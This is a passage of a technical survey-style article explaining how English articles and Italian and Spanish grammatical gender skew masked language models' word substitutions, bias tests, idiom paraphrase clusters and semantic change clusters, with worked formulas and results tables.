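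That would make sense, because BERT sometimes has to predict a hidden article during training, and the choice between *a* and *an* depends on how the next word begins. But the example is weak evidence by itself. Nine of the 19 gold substitutes for *interest* also start with a vowel sound, so seven out of ten is not far above what meaning alone could produce. *Actively* and *attracting* are stronger evidence, since they are poor substitutes that share little with *interest* beyond a general topic and an initial vowel.

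### Why reranking raises both accuracy and agreement

Reranking improves the English F scores on conceivable words by 0.5 points with BERT and 3.0 with DeBERTa-V3. With BERT, it also raises the agreement rate from 18.0 to 24.0 percent after *an* and from 86.8 to 88.4 percent after *a*.

To rerank *hike*, the system has to compute the word's vector in "with an hike in the conversion price", a sequence that hardly ever occurs in the model's training data. *Upsurge* fits normally after *an*. Wada and colleagues suggest that two words get similar vectors in a sentence when they combine with the surrounding words in similar ways. This usually helps, because a word that goes with the same prepositions and adjectives as the target is often a better substitute. But next to an article, it also favours words whose first sound matches the article.

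Accuracy can still rise because these cases are rare. If reranking lowered the score by 10 points on every noun directly after *a* or *an*, the average F score would drop by only about 0.3 points, less than the gain with either model.

Higher agreement can also bring the results closer to the gold rate. After *an*, reranking with BERT raises the number of words that agree with the article from 9 in 50 to 12, and the gold rate corresponds to about 13. The spelling filter had made the count too low, and reranking happens to raise it again.

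A simple fix would be to correct the article before computing the candidate's vector, so that the system compares "an increase" with "a hike". Wada, Baldwin and Lau (2023) took a related step in a later system that replaces difficult words with simpler ones. In English, the system swaps *a* and *an* before generating candidates, to lessen the article's influence. It also generates substitutes from additional sentences, so the result depends less on any single article.

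### Substitution methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use masked language models for substitution. ConCat, the system that Vladika and colleagues tested on their coworkers, uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It gives RoBERTa both the original sentence and the masked copy, so for *increase* the input would contain *an* twice, before the target and before the gap. The visible target should weaken the article's influence, as it does in BERT-K, but RoBERTa is still predicting a word that follows *an*. ConCat then uses WordNet, a database of word relations, to remove opposites and grammatical variants of the target.

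One of Vladika and colleagues' measures would also reward a system for choosing substitutes that agree with the article. They computed perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. On Swords, the average was 66.8 for the original sentences, 74.7 with ConCat's substitutes and 83.1 with the gold substitutes. They suggest that ConCat's substitutes may score better than the gold ones because they suit the context better. But "an hike" has high perplexity however well *hike* matches the meaning, so part of the gap between ConCat and the gold substitutes could come from grammatical clashes that the Swords annotators were told to ignore.

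The same issue affects Liu and Henao (2025), in *Learning to Substitute Words with Model-based Score Ranking*, who train a model to suggest better words without any human labels. They score each edited sentence by its log-probability under BART:

M(X̃) = Σ_n log p(x̃_n | x̃_1 … x̃_(n−1), X)

X is the original sentence, X̃ is the edited one, and x̃_n is the n-th token of X̃. When *hike* replaces *increase*, one term in the sum is the probability of *hike* given that the previous word is *an*. Training on this score therefore teaches the model to choose words that agree with the article. That suits Liu and Henao's task, which requires suggestions in the correct grammatical form. They report better results than GPT-4, LLaMA, BERT and BART.

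Hu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Candidate Ranking for Lexical Substitution via Holistic Sentence Semantics*, build directly on the similarity method. They use the same layers but compare every word of the sentence before and after the substitution:

Score(s, s′) = Σ_i w_i cos(f(x_i), f(x′_i))

Here s is the original sentence, s′ is the sentence with the candidate in it, and x_i and x′_i are their i-th tokens. The target has a weight w of 1, and the other words share a total weight of 1 according to how strongly they influence the target. With DeBERTa-V3, this method scores 64.4 on the Swords ranking task, where systems only order given candidates. Wada and colleagues' reranking formula scores 62.9, and people score 66.2.

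The comparison now includes the article, whose vector also depends on the noun after it, so a clash such as "an hike" could lower the score at both the noun and the article. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Vladika and colleagues measured agreement rates or reported separate results for targets after *a* and *an*, so the size of the effect in these systems is unknown.

The other current approach is to ask a large language model for a list. *Lexical Substitution as Causal Language Modeling* (Shi, Hauer and Kondrak, 2024) described the use of left-to-right models for this task as largely unexplored. *Evaluating Pretrained Causal Language Models for Synonymy* (Ivan, Ramisch and Nasr, 2025) found that such models recognised synonyms well but had trouble generating them in context. The study tested open models of up to 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

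The prompts differ in how they treat grammar. *Redefining Simplicity* (2025) gives models a sentence with a difficult word and asks for up to ten simpler substitutes, best first. The substitutes must preserve the meaning, but the prompt does not mention grammatical form. In *New Evaluation Paradigm for Lexical Simplification* (2025), GPT-3.5 and Gemini help human annotators by judging whether each substitute is simpler and keeps the meaning, but they are not asked about grammar. Zheng and Shani do require the same grammatical form, but none of the worked examples in their prompts has a target word after *a* or *an*.

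A prompted model lists its suggestions after the sentence, so each one follows another suggestion or a punctuation mark rather than *an*. The article therefore can't affect them as directly as it affects BERT's predictions. The prompt still contains "an increase", however, so the model might favour words that fit after *an*, especially if it is asked for direct replacements.

In Zheng and Shani's procedure, articles cannot affect some of the candidates, because one of the models that suggest them, Qwen2.5-72B, is given only the word and its part of speech. A second model, Llama-3.3-70B, is given the sentence, and further candidates come from WordNet. A third model, gpt-oss-120B, then uses the sentence to filter the candidates. For *safety* in a passage about sun protection, it kept three of 43.

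The article could influence that last decision, and Zheng and Shani's data would be large enough to check. It contains 2.33 million uses of nouns, verbs and adjectives, with up to 25 per word. For pairs such as *increase* and *hike*, a researcher could compare how often the judge accepts the substitute after *an* and after *the*. If it accepts *hike* less often after *an*, either the article is affecting its judgement of meaning or the judge is applying the rule about grammatical form strictly. Repeating the test without that rule would distinguish between the two explanations.

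## Articles that mark gender in Italian and Spanish

Every Italian and Spanish noun is masculine or feminine, and its articles, adjectives and some participles must match it in gender. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, give the Spanish pair *el niño pequeño* ("the small boy") and *la niña pequeña* ("the small girl"), where all three words change. If a model has to predict the noun, the other two words still reveal its gender.

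For objects, gender has little to do with meaning. The word for "sun" is masculine in Spanish and feminine in German, and the word for "moon" is the other way round. Masculine and feminine articles also each rule out many words, whereas English *a* rules out few. Wada and colleagues therefore expected agreement to distort a model's suggestions more in Italian than in English.

### Agreement rates in Italian

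To test this, they used an Italian lexical substitution data set from the EVALITA 2009 workshop. They ran BERT-K with an Italian BERT and compared it with their similarity method. For nouns directly after *un*, *una*, *la*, *le*, *il* or *i*, they looked up the gender of each system's top ten suggestions in a dictionary.

| | *un* | *una* | *la/le* | *il/i* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold substitutes | 55.6% | 63.3% | 69.0% | 67.0% |
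| BERT-K, no reranking | 90.0% | 87.5% | 90.3% | 87.4% |
| BERT-K | 93.3% | 92.5% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| Similarity, no reranking or filter | 62.4% | 65.0% | 69.4% | 60.7% |
| Similarity, no reranking | 70.5% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.6% |
| Similarity | 81.9% | 89.2% | 92.6% | 85.2% |

After *un*, more than four in ten gold substitutes are feminine, but fewer than one in ten of BERT-K's suggestions are. Compared with the gold substitutes, BERT-K's odds of a matching gender are about 11 times as high after *un*, 7 times after *una* and *la/le*, and 6 times after *il/i*. The corresponding factors in English were 3.5 for *an* and 2.5 for *a*. The comparison is rough because the BERT models and data differ between languages, but it supports the prediction that gender has the stronger effect.

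The Italian figures also rest on more data than the English figures for *an*, which come from five sentences. With ten suggestions per sentence, the reported rates match whole numbers of words if there were 21 sentences with *un*, 12 with *una* and 34 with *la* or *le*. For *il* and *i*, the smallest number of sentences that fits is 46.

The article may not cause the whole effect, because BERT-K's input also includes the target noun, whose ending often shows its gender, and any adjectives that agree with it. Wada and colleagues give no Italian figures for BERT-M, which hides the target. They also check only gender, so *sport* would count as a match after *il* even though it needs *lo*.

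The gold rates themselves are higher than they would be if gender did not affect the choice of substitute. In that case, the rate for masculine targets would be the share of masculine nouns among all substitutes, the rate for feminine targets would be the share of feminine nouns, and the two would add up to about 100 percent. They add up to 119 percent for the indefinite articles and 136 percent for the definite ones. Part of the reason may be that words for people often have to keep their gender, since a substitute for *ragazza* ("girl") should also refer to a female. Synonyms can also share an ending that determines their gender, and the article may have influenced the annotators. A system can therefore favour the target's gender to some extent without making a mistake.

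The similarity method comes close to the gold rates when it uses neither reranking nor the spelling filter. This is a little surprising because, while the article before an English noun varies, Italian *crescita* ("growth") is feminine in all 300 sampled sentences, so its average should keep a clear trace of gender. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Gonen and colleagues, which found that in an older type of word vector, Italian nouns of the same gender were closer together than their English translations. Yet the method's rates are within seven points of gold for every article, and the rate for *il/i* is too low rather than too high. Gender is probably only a small part of what these vectors encode, so it has little effect on the cosine.

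The spelling filter raises agreement in Italian, most of all after *un*, but lowers it in English after *an*. This is possibly because the filter in Italian also removes words that differ by one letter and have the opposite gender, such as *ragazzo* ("boy") for *ragazza* ("girl").

Reranking has a much larger effect. It raises the similarity method's rate from 66.7 to 89.2 percent after *una* and from 69.7 to 92.6 percent after *la* or *le*, nearly as high as BERT-K's.

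### Why reranking stops helping

| | F | Top suggestion | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-K, no reranking | 15.6 | 17.4 | 43.3 |
| BERT-K | 14.3 | 14.4 | 39.1 |
| Similarity, BERT, no reranking or filter | 17.5 | 17.4 | 48.7 |
| Similarity, BERT, no reranking | 17.5 | 19.1 | 48.4 |
| Similarity, BERT | 17.3 | 19.9 | 47.5 |
| Similarity, ELECTRA, no reranking | 18.9 | 21.3 | 51.0 |
| Similarity, ELECTRA | 19.0 | 21.0 | 51.2 |

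The last two columns give the workshop's own precision scores, which compare a system's first suggestion and its first ten with the gold substitutes. A 2016 system by Hintz and Biemann, which takes candidates from a dictionary-like database and ranks them with a trained model, scores 16.2 and 41.3. Without reranking, BERT-K scores higher than that system, but reranking lowers its scores below that system's.

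Reranking raised BERT-K's strict F score on conceivable words from 24.4 to 30.4 in English but lowered it from 15.6 to 14.3 in Italian. Wada and colleagues attribute the difference to grammatical gender. In Italian, they say, reranking ranks words of the target's gender higher, even when a word of the other gender is a better synonym.

This explains why reranking helps less in Italian, but it does not fully explain BERT-K's drop. Reranking raises BERT-K's agreement rates by only 3 to 5 points, because nearly all its candidates already have the right gender. It raises the similarity method's rates by 11 to 23 points, yet that method's F score with BERT falls by only 0.2. If gender agreement were the main cause, the similarity method should lose more than BERT-K. The choice of layers could matter, since BERT-K reranks with the last layer alone, while the similarity method uses many. Other kinds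 of agreement could also matter, since the F scores cover all targets and the agreement rates cover only nouns after six articles.

### Changing the gender of a Spanish noun

The substitution experiments compare systems with human judgements. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, instead changed the grammar of Spanish sentences and measured how a model's predictions moved. Their program starts from a dependency tree, a diagram of which word depends on which. It picks a noun, changes its gender or number, and then changes the words that have to agree with it:

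- *El programador talentoso escribió el código.*
- *La programadora talentosa escribió el código.*

Both sentences mean "The talented programmer wrote the code". The second *el* stays the same because it belongs to *código*. When the program changes the number of a subject, it changes the verb too.

The program could change gender only for nouns that refer to people or animals. *Puente* ("bridge"), for example, is always masculine, so making it feminine would require a different word. A native speaker checked 100 of the altered sentences and judged 73 percent correct, including 76 percent of those with changed gender and 70 percent of those with changed number.

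Amini and colleagues then hid a word in both versions and compared the predictions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked language model. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_w P(w) log(P(w)/M(w)) + ½ Σ_w Q(w) log(Q(w)/M(w))

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and M(w) is the average of P(w) and Q(w). The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they become more different.

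| Hidden word | Gender changed | Number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner | 4.85 | 6.93 |
| Noun | 3.75 | 5.50 |
| Adjective | 2.29 | 5.63 |

The divergence cannot normally exceed 1 with base-2 logarithms. Amini and colleagues do not say how they scaled their values, so the values are useful only for comparison with each other. The values also vary a lot between sentences.

The row for hidden nouns is the most relevant to substitution. With the noun hidden, the two versions differ only in the words that agree with it, so these words must cause the change in the predictions. This comparison is close to the direct test missing for English *an*, though it changes adjectives as well as the article. It does not measure how many good substitutes the model loses. For nouns that refer to people, part of the change is that the model predicts *programadora* instead of *programador*,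 which is correct after *la*.

Gender affects adjectives least. Amini and colleagues suggest this is because many Spanish adjectives, such as *inteligente*, have one form for both genders. Nearly all Spanish adjectives have a separate plural form, which would explain why number affects them much more.

Much of the change was similar from sentence to sentence. Amini and colleagues averaged the difference between the masculine and feminine vectors over many sentences, then added or subtracted this average to predict the effect of a gender change. The remaining divergence was 0.67 for determiners, 1.53 for nouns and 0.90 for adjectives, well below the original values. This fits the Italian results, since gender can strongly affect the predicted words but have little effect on overall similarity if it lies mostly along a few directions in the vectors.

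### When grammar looks like social bias

Researchers also use fill-in tests to measure social bias, for example whether a model associates engineers with men. In a language with grammatical gender, the wording of the test can give away the answer. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, showed this by running the same test on an English and a German BERT. They combined 18 words for people with 60 professions in five sentence patterns, such as "My mother, the firefighter, had a good day at work." The score is

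log(P(person word | profession visible) / P(person word | profession hidden))

A positive score means that the profession makes the person word more likely. The table shows average scores.

| Who mostly does the job | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Both about equally | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
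| Men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

The English scores depend on who usually does the job, but the German scores barely do, because the German sentence about the mother uses *Feuerwehrfrau*, a word that refers only to a female firefighter. A score of 2.14 means that showing the model the profession makes the female word about 8.5 times as likely, even for jobs that few women do. Bartl and colleagues conclude that the German test does not capture social bias. The sentences still contain a gender cue when the profession is hidden, because they hid only nouns and left determiners such as *meine* ("my", feminine) in place.

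Spanish has the same problem, even with nouns that have nothing to do with people. McCurdy and Serbetçi trained word vectors on film subtitles and measured whether feminine nouns were closer to words like *girl*, and masculine nouns to words like *boy*. This association scored 2.38, compared with 0.13 (not statistically significant) for the stereotype that links men with careers and women with family. They then replaced every word in the subtitles with its dictionary form, which removes most gender marking from articles and adjectives. The association between nouns and gendered words fell below 0.2, so most of it came from agreement.

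More recent masked language models show a similar effect. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, collected about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French and put them into neutral sentences. They subtracted the average feminine vector from the average masculine one to get a grammatical gender direction, then removed this direction from the vectors. The remaining gap between masculine and feminine nouns, as a share of the original gap, gives the reduction:

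reduction = 1 − (gap after removal / gap before removal)

In the three Spanish models, the gap shrank by 96 to 98 percent. The gap between the words in 100 pairs such as *profesor* and *profesora* shrank by only 8 to 22 percent, so the method did not erase the difference between words for men and women. But because these words refer to men and women, the result does not show whether the models kept stereotypes about professions.

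Another approach is to remove the cue from the test. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), who reviewed 106 papers for *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, describe researchers rewording French test sentences to avoid gendered endings. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, points out that *Ella es ___* ("She is ___") favours *ingeniera* over *ingeniero* for purely grammatical reasons. Sun's test leaves both the pronoun and the profession blank, and the model chooses between *Él/ingeniero* and *Ella/ingeniera*, both grammatical.

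Sun asked six models each question ten times. The score is 0 if a model splits its answers evenly and 1 if it always gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is the stereotype. Random choices would average about 0.25. For gender, the average was 0.310 in Spanish and 0.247 in English, but the questions in the two languages came from different Reddit posts. Sun did not run the one-blank version for comparison, so the effect of removing the cue is unknown.

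Another way to remove the effect of gender agreement is to add the probabilities of a word's masculine and feminine forms. Amini and colleagues masked adjectives next to masculine and feminine versions of the same noun, and added the probabilities of *hermoso* and *hermosa* ("beautiful"). XLM-RoBERTa still gave this adjective more probability with feminine nouns, and gave *racional* ("rational") more with masculine ones. These differences are better evidence of a stereotype than differences that agreement could explain.

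A test can also miss bias if it supplies the article. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that translate sentences about professions from English. In 97 to 100 percent of the translations checked, the profession had the same gender as the article before it, so the gender was in effect fixed once the model wrote the article. When the English sentence gave no clue, one of the models, TowerPlus, used the masculine 89.1 percent of the time in Italian and 92.8 percent in Spanish. A test that provided *il* or *la* and had the model fill in only the noun would not detect this preference.

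Agreement can also make a model look less biased. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) tested whether seven models could pick the right German pronoun for a person mentioned earlier, sometimes with sentences about someone else in between. Accuracy was 66.5 percent for *er* ("he") and 63.2 percent for *sie* ("she"). The difference was not significant, whereas earlier work in English had found a significant one. Mewes and colleagues attribute this to German articles and nouns, which repeat the person's gender. A model with the same stereotypes could therefore score better in German because the grammar provides more gender cues.

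## Clusters of idiom uses that form around an article

An article can also affect how a system groups uses of a phrase by meaning. *Unsupervised Paraphrasing of Multiword Expressions* (Wada, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that replaces idioms such as *swan song* with literal wording such as *final performance*. The system sorts sentences containing the idiom into clusters, each meant to capture one sense, and finds paraphrases for each cluster. For *inner circle*, one cluster formed around the article *an*.

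*Swan song* is a multiword expression, a phrase whose meaning can be far from the meanings of its words. The system needs only web text and a masked language model to paraphrase it, with no dictionary or labelled examples. On a 2022 shared task on the similarity of sentences containing idioms, the system scored higher than every unsupervised entry.

### From 300 sentences to a paraphrase

The system collects up to 300 sentences that contain the expression and drops those whose nearby words are too similar. In each remaining sentence, it replaces the whole expression with one mask symbol and takes the model's final vector at that position, *h*, from which the model computes word probabilities. Hiding the expression keeps the literal meanings of *swan* and *song* out of *h*, but it also makes *h* depend entirely on the surrounding text.

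The system then clusters the vectors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996) introduced in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within the radius. The algorithm starts a cluster from any core point and adds every point within its radius. It repeats this for each core point it adds until the cluster stops growing, then starts a new cluster from a core point that isn't yet in one. Points that aren't within the radius of any core point count as noise.

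Unlike K-means, DBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance, so an expression with one sense could in principle end up with just one cluster. For the smaller BERT, Wada and colleagues set the radius to 0.4, using a cosine-based distance. The minimum number of points is 3 percent of the sentences, or 9 out of 300. A few similar sentences can therefore form a cluster even if they share only their phrasing.

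For a cluster S of N sentences, the system averages the vectors and computes word probabilities from the average:

P(y | S) ∝ exp(E_y · h̄ + b_y), where h̄ = (1/N) Σ_i h_i

The ten most probable words become candidates. The system adds ten two-token phrases, which it finds by putting two mask symbols in the gap and filling them one at a time, in both orders. It then reranks the candidates by how well each helps the model predict hidden words from the surrounding text. To paraphrase the idiom in a new sentence, it masks the idiom and uses the cluster whose average vector is closest.

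### Three clusters for *inner circle*

Wada and colleagues list a sample sentence and the best paraphrase for each cluster.

| Part of the sample sentence | Best paraphrase |
|---|---|
| "choose their inner circle and cabinet" | personal staff |
| "who I let into my inner circle of friends" | small group |
| "Developing an inner circle of great thinkers" | array |

Most sentences in the *array* cluster contain "an inner circle of", and all its paraphrase candidates, including *entire army*, *elite group* and *alliance*, start with a vowel sound. Wada and colleagues consider the cluster similar in meaning to the *small group* cluster and attribute the split to article-noun agreement.

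*Elite group* is a reasonable paraphrase, and it fits after *an* because *elite* separates the article from *group*. A single-word paraphrase has to start with a vowel sound itself, and the system's first choice, *array*, is a poor one. "An array of" is a common phrase, but it suggests a wide range of people rather than a trusted few.

The split also affects how new sentences are grouped. "She has an inner circle of advisers" would probably go to the *array* cluster, and "she trusts her inner circle of advisers" to the *small group* cluster, although *inner circle* means the same in both.

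The word *of* may have contributed, because "an ___ of" suits words for quantities and collections. But *of* also follows the idiom in the sample sentence for *small group*, so it probably doesn't explain the split by itself. It also doesn't explain why every candidate starts with a vowel sound.

Wada and colleagues give examples of this effect but do not count how often it happens. Their English paraphrasing test uses 214 expressions, and only those that start with a vowel sound would normally directly follow *an*. Clusters could also form around *a*, but they would be harder to notice because most English words start with a consonant sound.

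### Why mask vectors carry the article

The stored vectors E_y and biases b_y are the same in every sentence, so the article can change the predictions only by changing *h*, the vector that the system clusters.

In the invented example about prices, *an* multiplied the odds of each vowel-initial word against each consonant-initial word by 99. Let h be the vector after a word that goes with any noun, such as *my*, and h′ the vector after *an*, with everything else about the gap unchanged. For any vowel-initial word v and consonant-initial word c, the same change in the odds requires

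(E_v − E_c) · (h′ − h) = ln 99 ≈ 4.6

Because the biases cancel out, *an* has to move the vector in a direction that separates vowel-initial words from consonant-initial ones, regardless of the masked idiom or its sense. Sentences with *an* share this shift, which tends to bring their vectors closer together.

The equation doesn't show how large the shift is compared with other differences between the vectors. Sense also affects the predictions, and the system separated the literal use of *closed book* (*book*) from the idiomatic one (*complete mystery*). The sense of *inner circle* hardly varies, so nearby words account for more of the difference between sentences.

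The *array* and *small group* clusters would have merged if any core point in one had been within DBSCAN's radius of 0.4 from a core point in the other. With distance defined as one minus the cosine, even the closest pair of core points across the two clusters therefore had a cosine below 0.6. Some of that distance must come from other words in the sentences.

Averaging within such a cluster preserves the article's effect. A word's score is linear in *h*, so its score for the average vector equals the average of its scores in the individual sentences. Suppose *an* comes before the idiom in 30 of 300 sentences, and the word before it in the other 270 goes with any noun. Averaging all 300 vectors multiplies the odds of vowel-initial words by 99^0.1, or about 1.6. If the 30 sentences form their own cluster, the factor for that cluster is 99.

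Reranking may not correct this. The system hides the five surrounding words with the highest attention weights and adds up the log-probabilities of recovering them with a candidate in the gap. It can hide articles, but it skips punctuation and word pieces. If it hides *an*, the score includes P(an | candidate, context), the factor in Bayes' rule that counts against *hike* as a substitute for *increase*. Reranking also can't restore *small group* if it never became a candidate.

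### Clusters and paraphrases shaped by other words

The uses of *silver bullet* form two clusters that differ in grammar. In one, it is a noun, as in "it isn't a silver bullet", and the best paraphrase is *perfect solution*. In the other, it modifies a noun, as in "no silver bullet machine learning algorithm", and the best paraphrase is *single practical*. The meaning is nearly the same in both, but the split is somewhat useful because a paraphrase that works as a noun may not work as a modifier. The split for *inner circle* is less useful, since *small group* would fit both clusters if *an* were changed to *a*.

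Some clusters come from accidental matches. One cluster for *small fry*, which means an unimportant person or thing, consists of sentences about a "small fry pan". The cluster's best paraphrase is *small metal*.

The system's best paraphrase of *lip service*, or insincere agreement, is *more attention*. The idiom usually appears in "pay lip service to", and *attention* is one of the few words that fit between *pay* and *to*. "They pay more attention to the idea" almost reverses the meaning of "They pay lip service to the idea". Better clustering would not help much, because most of the sentences contain *pay*.

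Wada and colleagues suggest treating *pay lip service to* as the whole expression, as some dictionaries do. That wouldn't work for "It wasn't just lip service", where *lip service* appears on its own. They describe idioms after *a* or *an* as a similar problem. Hiding the article along with *inner circle* would remove the restriction on the replacement's first sound, but the system generates at most two tokens, so it couldn't produce the three-word phrase *a small group*.

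### What clustering does for accuracy

Wada and colleagues compared clustering methods by how often the correct paraphrase was the system's first suggestion or among its first five or ten. The table gives these percentages for the smaller BERT in English and, for comparison, the first-suggestion percentages in Portuguese.

| Clustering | First | First five | First ten | First, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
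| None | 6.5 | 15.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |
| K-means, 2 clusters | 7.7 | 16.5 | 23.2 | 9.8 |
| K-means, 3 clusters | 7.2 | 16.0 | 22.5 | 9.9 |
| K-means, 4 clusters | 6.2 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 10.1 |
| X-means | 7.8 | 16.4 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
| DBSCAN | 8.2 | 18.4 | 24.3 | 10.6 |

The scores are low partly because the test accepts only one paraphrase per idiom. For *swan song*, it accepts *final performance* but not *last performance*.

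DBSCAN raises the score for the first suggestion from 6.5 to 8.2 percent in English but makes no real difference for the first ten. Wada and colleagues explain that without clusters, the system mixes paraphrases for different senses and the right one is often somewhere in the list, but choosing the wrong cluster can ruin the whole list. They attribute DBSCAN's advantage to its flexible number of clusters and its removal of vague sentences, such as "Does anyone in the inner circle know if he's ok?"

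In English, k-means with four clusters does worse than no clustering. It has to split the uses of every expression into four groups, so if an expression has only one sense, it must split them by something else, possibly the article. But the result doesn't show that articles are the cause, because smaller clusters also provide fewer sentences to average, and more clusters give the system more chances to pick the wrong one. In Portuguese, four clusters slightly improve the first suggestion.

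None of these scores is for idioms after *an* alone. DBSCAN gives the best first suggestions even though it produced the *array* cluster, so on average its benefits outweigh the harm from such clusters, but the comparison does not show how large that harm is. As with substitution, Wada and colleagues expect a stronger effect in languages with grammatical gender, but they do not measure it for idioms.

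Merging more sentences would reduce unnecessary splits, but it could hide rare senses. The system already paraphrases *big fish* as *large fish* every time, probably because the idiomatic sense, an important person, is rare in the text it collects. Allowing smaller clusters might recover that sense but split common senses further.

Unnecessary splits are a problem for single words too. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch, 2026) tested clustering methods on text with a natural mix of single-sense and multi-sense words. No unsupervised method beat putting all uses of each word in one cluster.

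### Removing the cue

Grammatical number can split clusters in much the same way. Yavas, Bernard and colleagues (2024) found this for the noun *area* in *Improving Word Sense Induction through Adversarial Forgetting of Morphosyntactic Information*. *Combining Neural Language Models for WordSense Induction* (2020) explains that a model may predict only plurals for a plural target and only singulars for a singular one, so the lists of predicted words never overlap even when the sense is the same. Systems that cluster these lists can fix this simply by converting the words to dictionary form. *Word Sense Induction with Neural biLM and Symmetric Patterns* (2018) points out that removing grammatical endings is much harder with raw vectors.

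Reducing predicted words to their dictionary forms does not remove the effect of *a* and *an*, since *alliance* and *group* have different dictionary forms. But the 2020 system can also insert the target word followed by *and* before the gap, as in "an inner circle and ___", to give the model more information about the target. This should also weaken the article's effect, because the predicted word now follows *and*.

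Another option is to give the visible word some weight. *Semantic Frame Induction using Masked Word Embeddings and Two-Step Clustering* (2021) clusters verbs using a weighted average of two vectors, one with the verb visible and one with it masked:

v = (1 − α) v_word + α v_mask

Lowering α reduces the influence of the masked vector, and probably that of the article too. But for an idiom, the visible words could bring back the literal meanings that masking was meant to keep out.

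Changing the article is more direct. In *Unsupervised Lexical Simplification with Context Augmentation*, Wada, Baldwin and Lau (2023) swap *a* and *an* for single words. An idiom system could do the same before clustering and average the vectors from the two versions. In the invented example, the two articles shift the scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their effects would cancel. Wada, Matsumoto and colleagues did not try this.

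More recent paraphrasing systems can change the article as they rewrite the sentence. *Edition 2.0 of the PARSEME Shared Task* (Scholivet, Savary and colleagues, 2026) describes five entries for idiom paraphrasing, including the organizers' baseline, all of which used large language models. Systems had to reword a whole sentence, and changes outside the idiom were welcome, so a system could replace "an inner circle" with "a small group".

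## Clusters that track spelling when the question is change of meaning

The uses of *inner circle* split into separate clusters partly because of the word before the idiom. Clusters can also form around the spelling of the target word, with *plane* in one and *planes* in another. This is a problem for lexical semantic change detection, the task of finding words whose meaning changed between two periods, because many systems treat each cluster as a sense. *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues, 2021) found that clusters of BERT vectors matched a word's spelling much better than its senses.

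### From clusters to a change score

The standard data come from *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020), a competition with 33 teams. It used text from two periods in each of English, German, Swedish and Latin. The English text dates from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010, and the German text from 1800–1899 and 1946–1990. The organisers chose 37 English and 48 German target words, mixing words that historical dictionaries list as changed in meaning with stable words of similar frequency.

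In the three modern languages, annotators compared pairs of uses of the same word on a scale from 1 (unrelated meanings) to 4 (identical meanings), with up to 100 uses per period. The organisers then subtracted 2.5 from each rating to get a weight, so ratings of 3 and 4 became positive and 1 and 2 negative. An algorithm sorted the uses into groups, each treated as a sense, by looking for the grouping with the least positive weight between groups and the least negative weight inside them.

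Schlechtweg and colleagues illustrate the result with *cell*:

| | Chamber | Biology | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Later period | 4 | 11 | 18 |

One task in the competition was to identify which words had gained or lost a sense, as *cell* did. The other was to rank words by degree of change, measured as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two rows after converting each to proportions. This distance is the square root of the divergence that Amini and colleagues used for Spanish. With base-2 logarithms it ranges from 0 to 1, and for *cell* it is 0.60.

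In *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations*, Giulianelli, Del Tredici and Fernández (2020) were the first to measure change of meaning automatically with BERT. They clustered the vectors for all uses of a word and compared the cluster proportions between periods. They chose the number of clusters, from 2 to 10, with the silhouette score, which is high when vectors are close to their own cluster and far from the others. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so even a word with one sense gets at least two clusters.

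Systems of this kind did badly in the competition. *SST-BERT at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Vani K, Mitrović and colleagues, 2020) reports Spearman correlations of 0.028 for English and 0.176 for German, on a scale where 1 means two rankings are the same and about 0 means they are unrelated. Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues won the part about gained and lost senses with an older method that used one fixed vector per word and period (*UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, 2020). Laicher and colleagues wanted to know why BERT did worse here when it was better at many other language tasks.

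### The adjusted Rand index

To see what a set of clusters reflects, one can compare it with other ways of grouping the same uses. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings match by counting pairs:

ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E), where E = A × B / T

T is the total number of pairs. A is the number of pairs that the first grouping puts together, B is the number that the second puts together, and S is the number that both put together. E is the value of S expected by chance for groups of these sizes. The index is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance. It can also be negative.

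In an invented sample of ten uses of *plane*, the four from the earlier period refer to a flat surface and the six from the later period refer to an aircraft.

| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Surface (earlier period) | 3 | 1 |
| Aircraft (later period) | 3 | 3 |

Ten uses make 45 pairs. Suppose an algorithm puts the six singulars in one cluster and the four plurals in another. The clusters contain 15 + 6 = 21 pairs, and so do the two senses. Only 9 pairs share both a cluster and a sense: three among the singular surfaces, three among the singular aircraft and three among the plural aircraft. The number expected by chance is 21 × 21 / 45 = 9.8. The index between clusters and senses is therefore (9 − 9.8) / (21 − 9.8) = −0.07, while the index between clusters and word form is 1. If the algorithm had clustered the uses by sense, the two values would be swapped.

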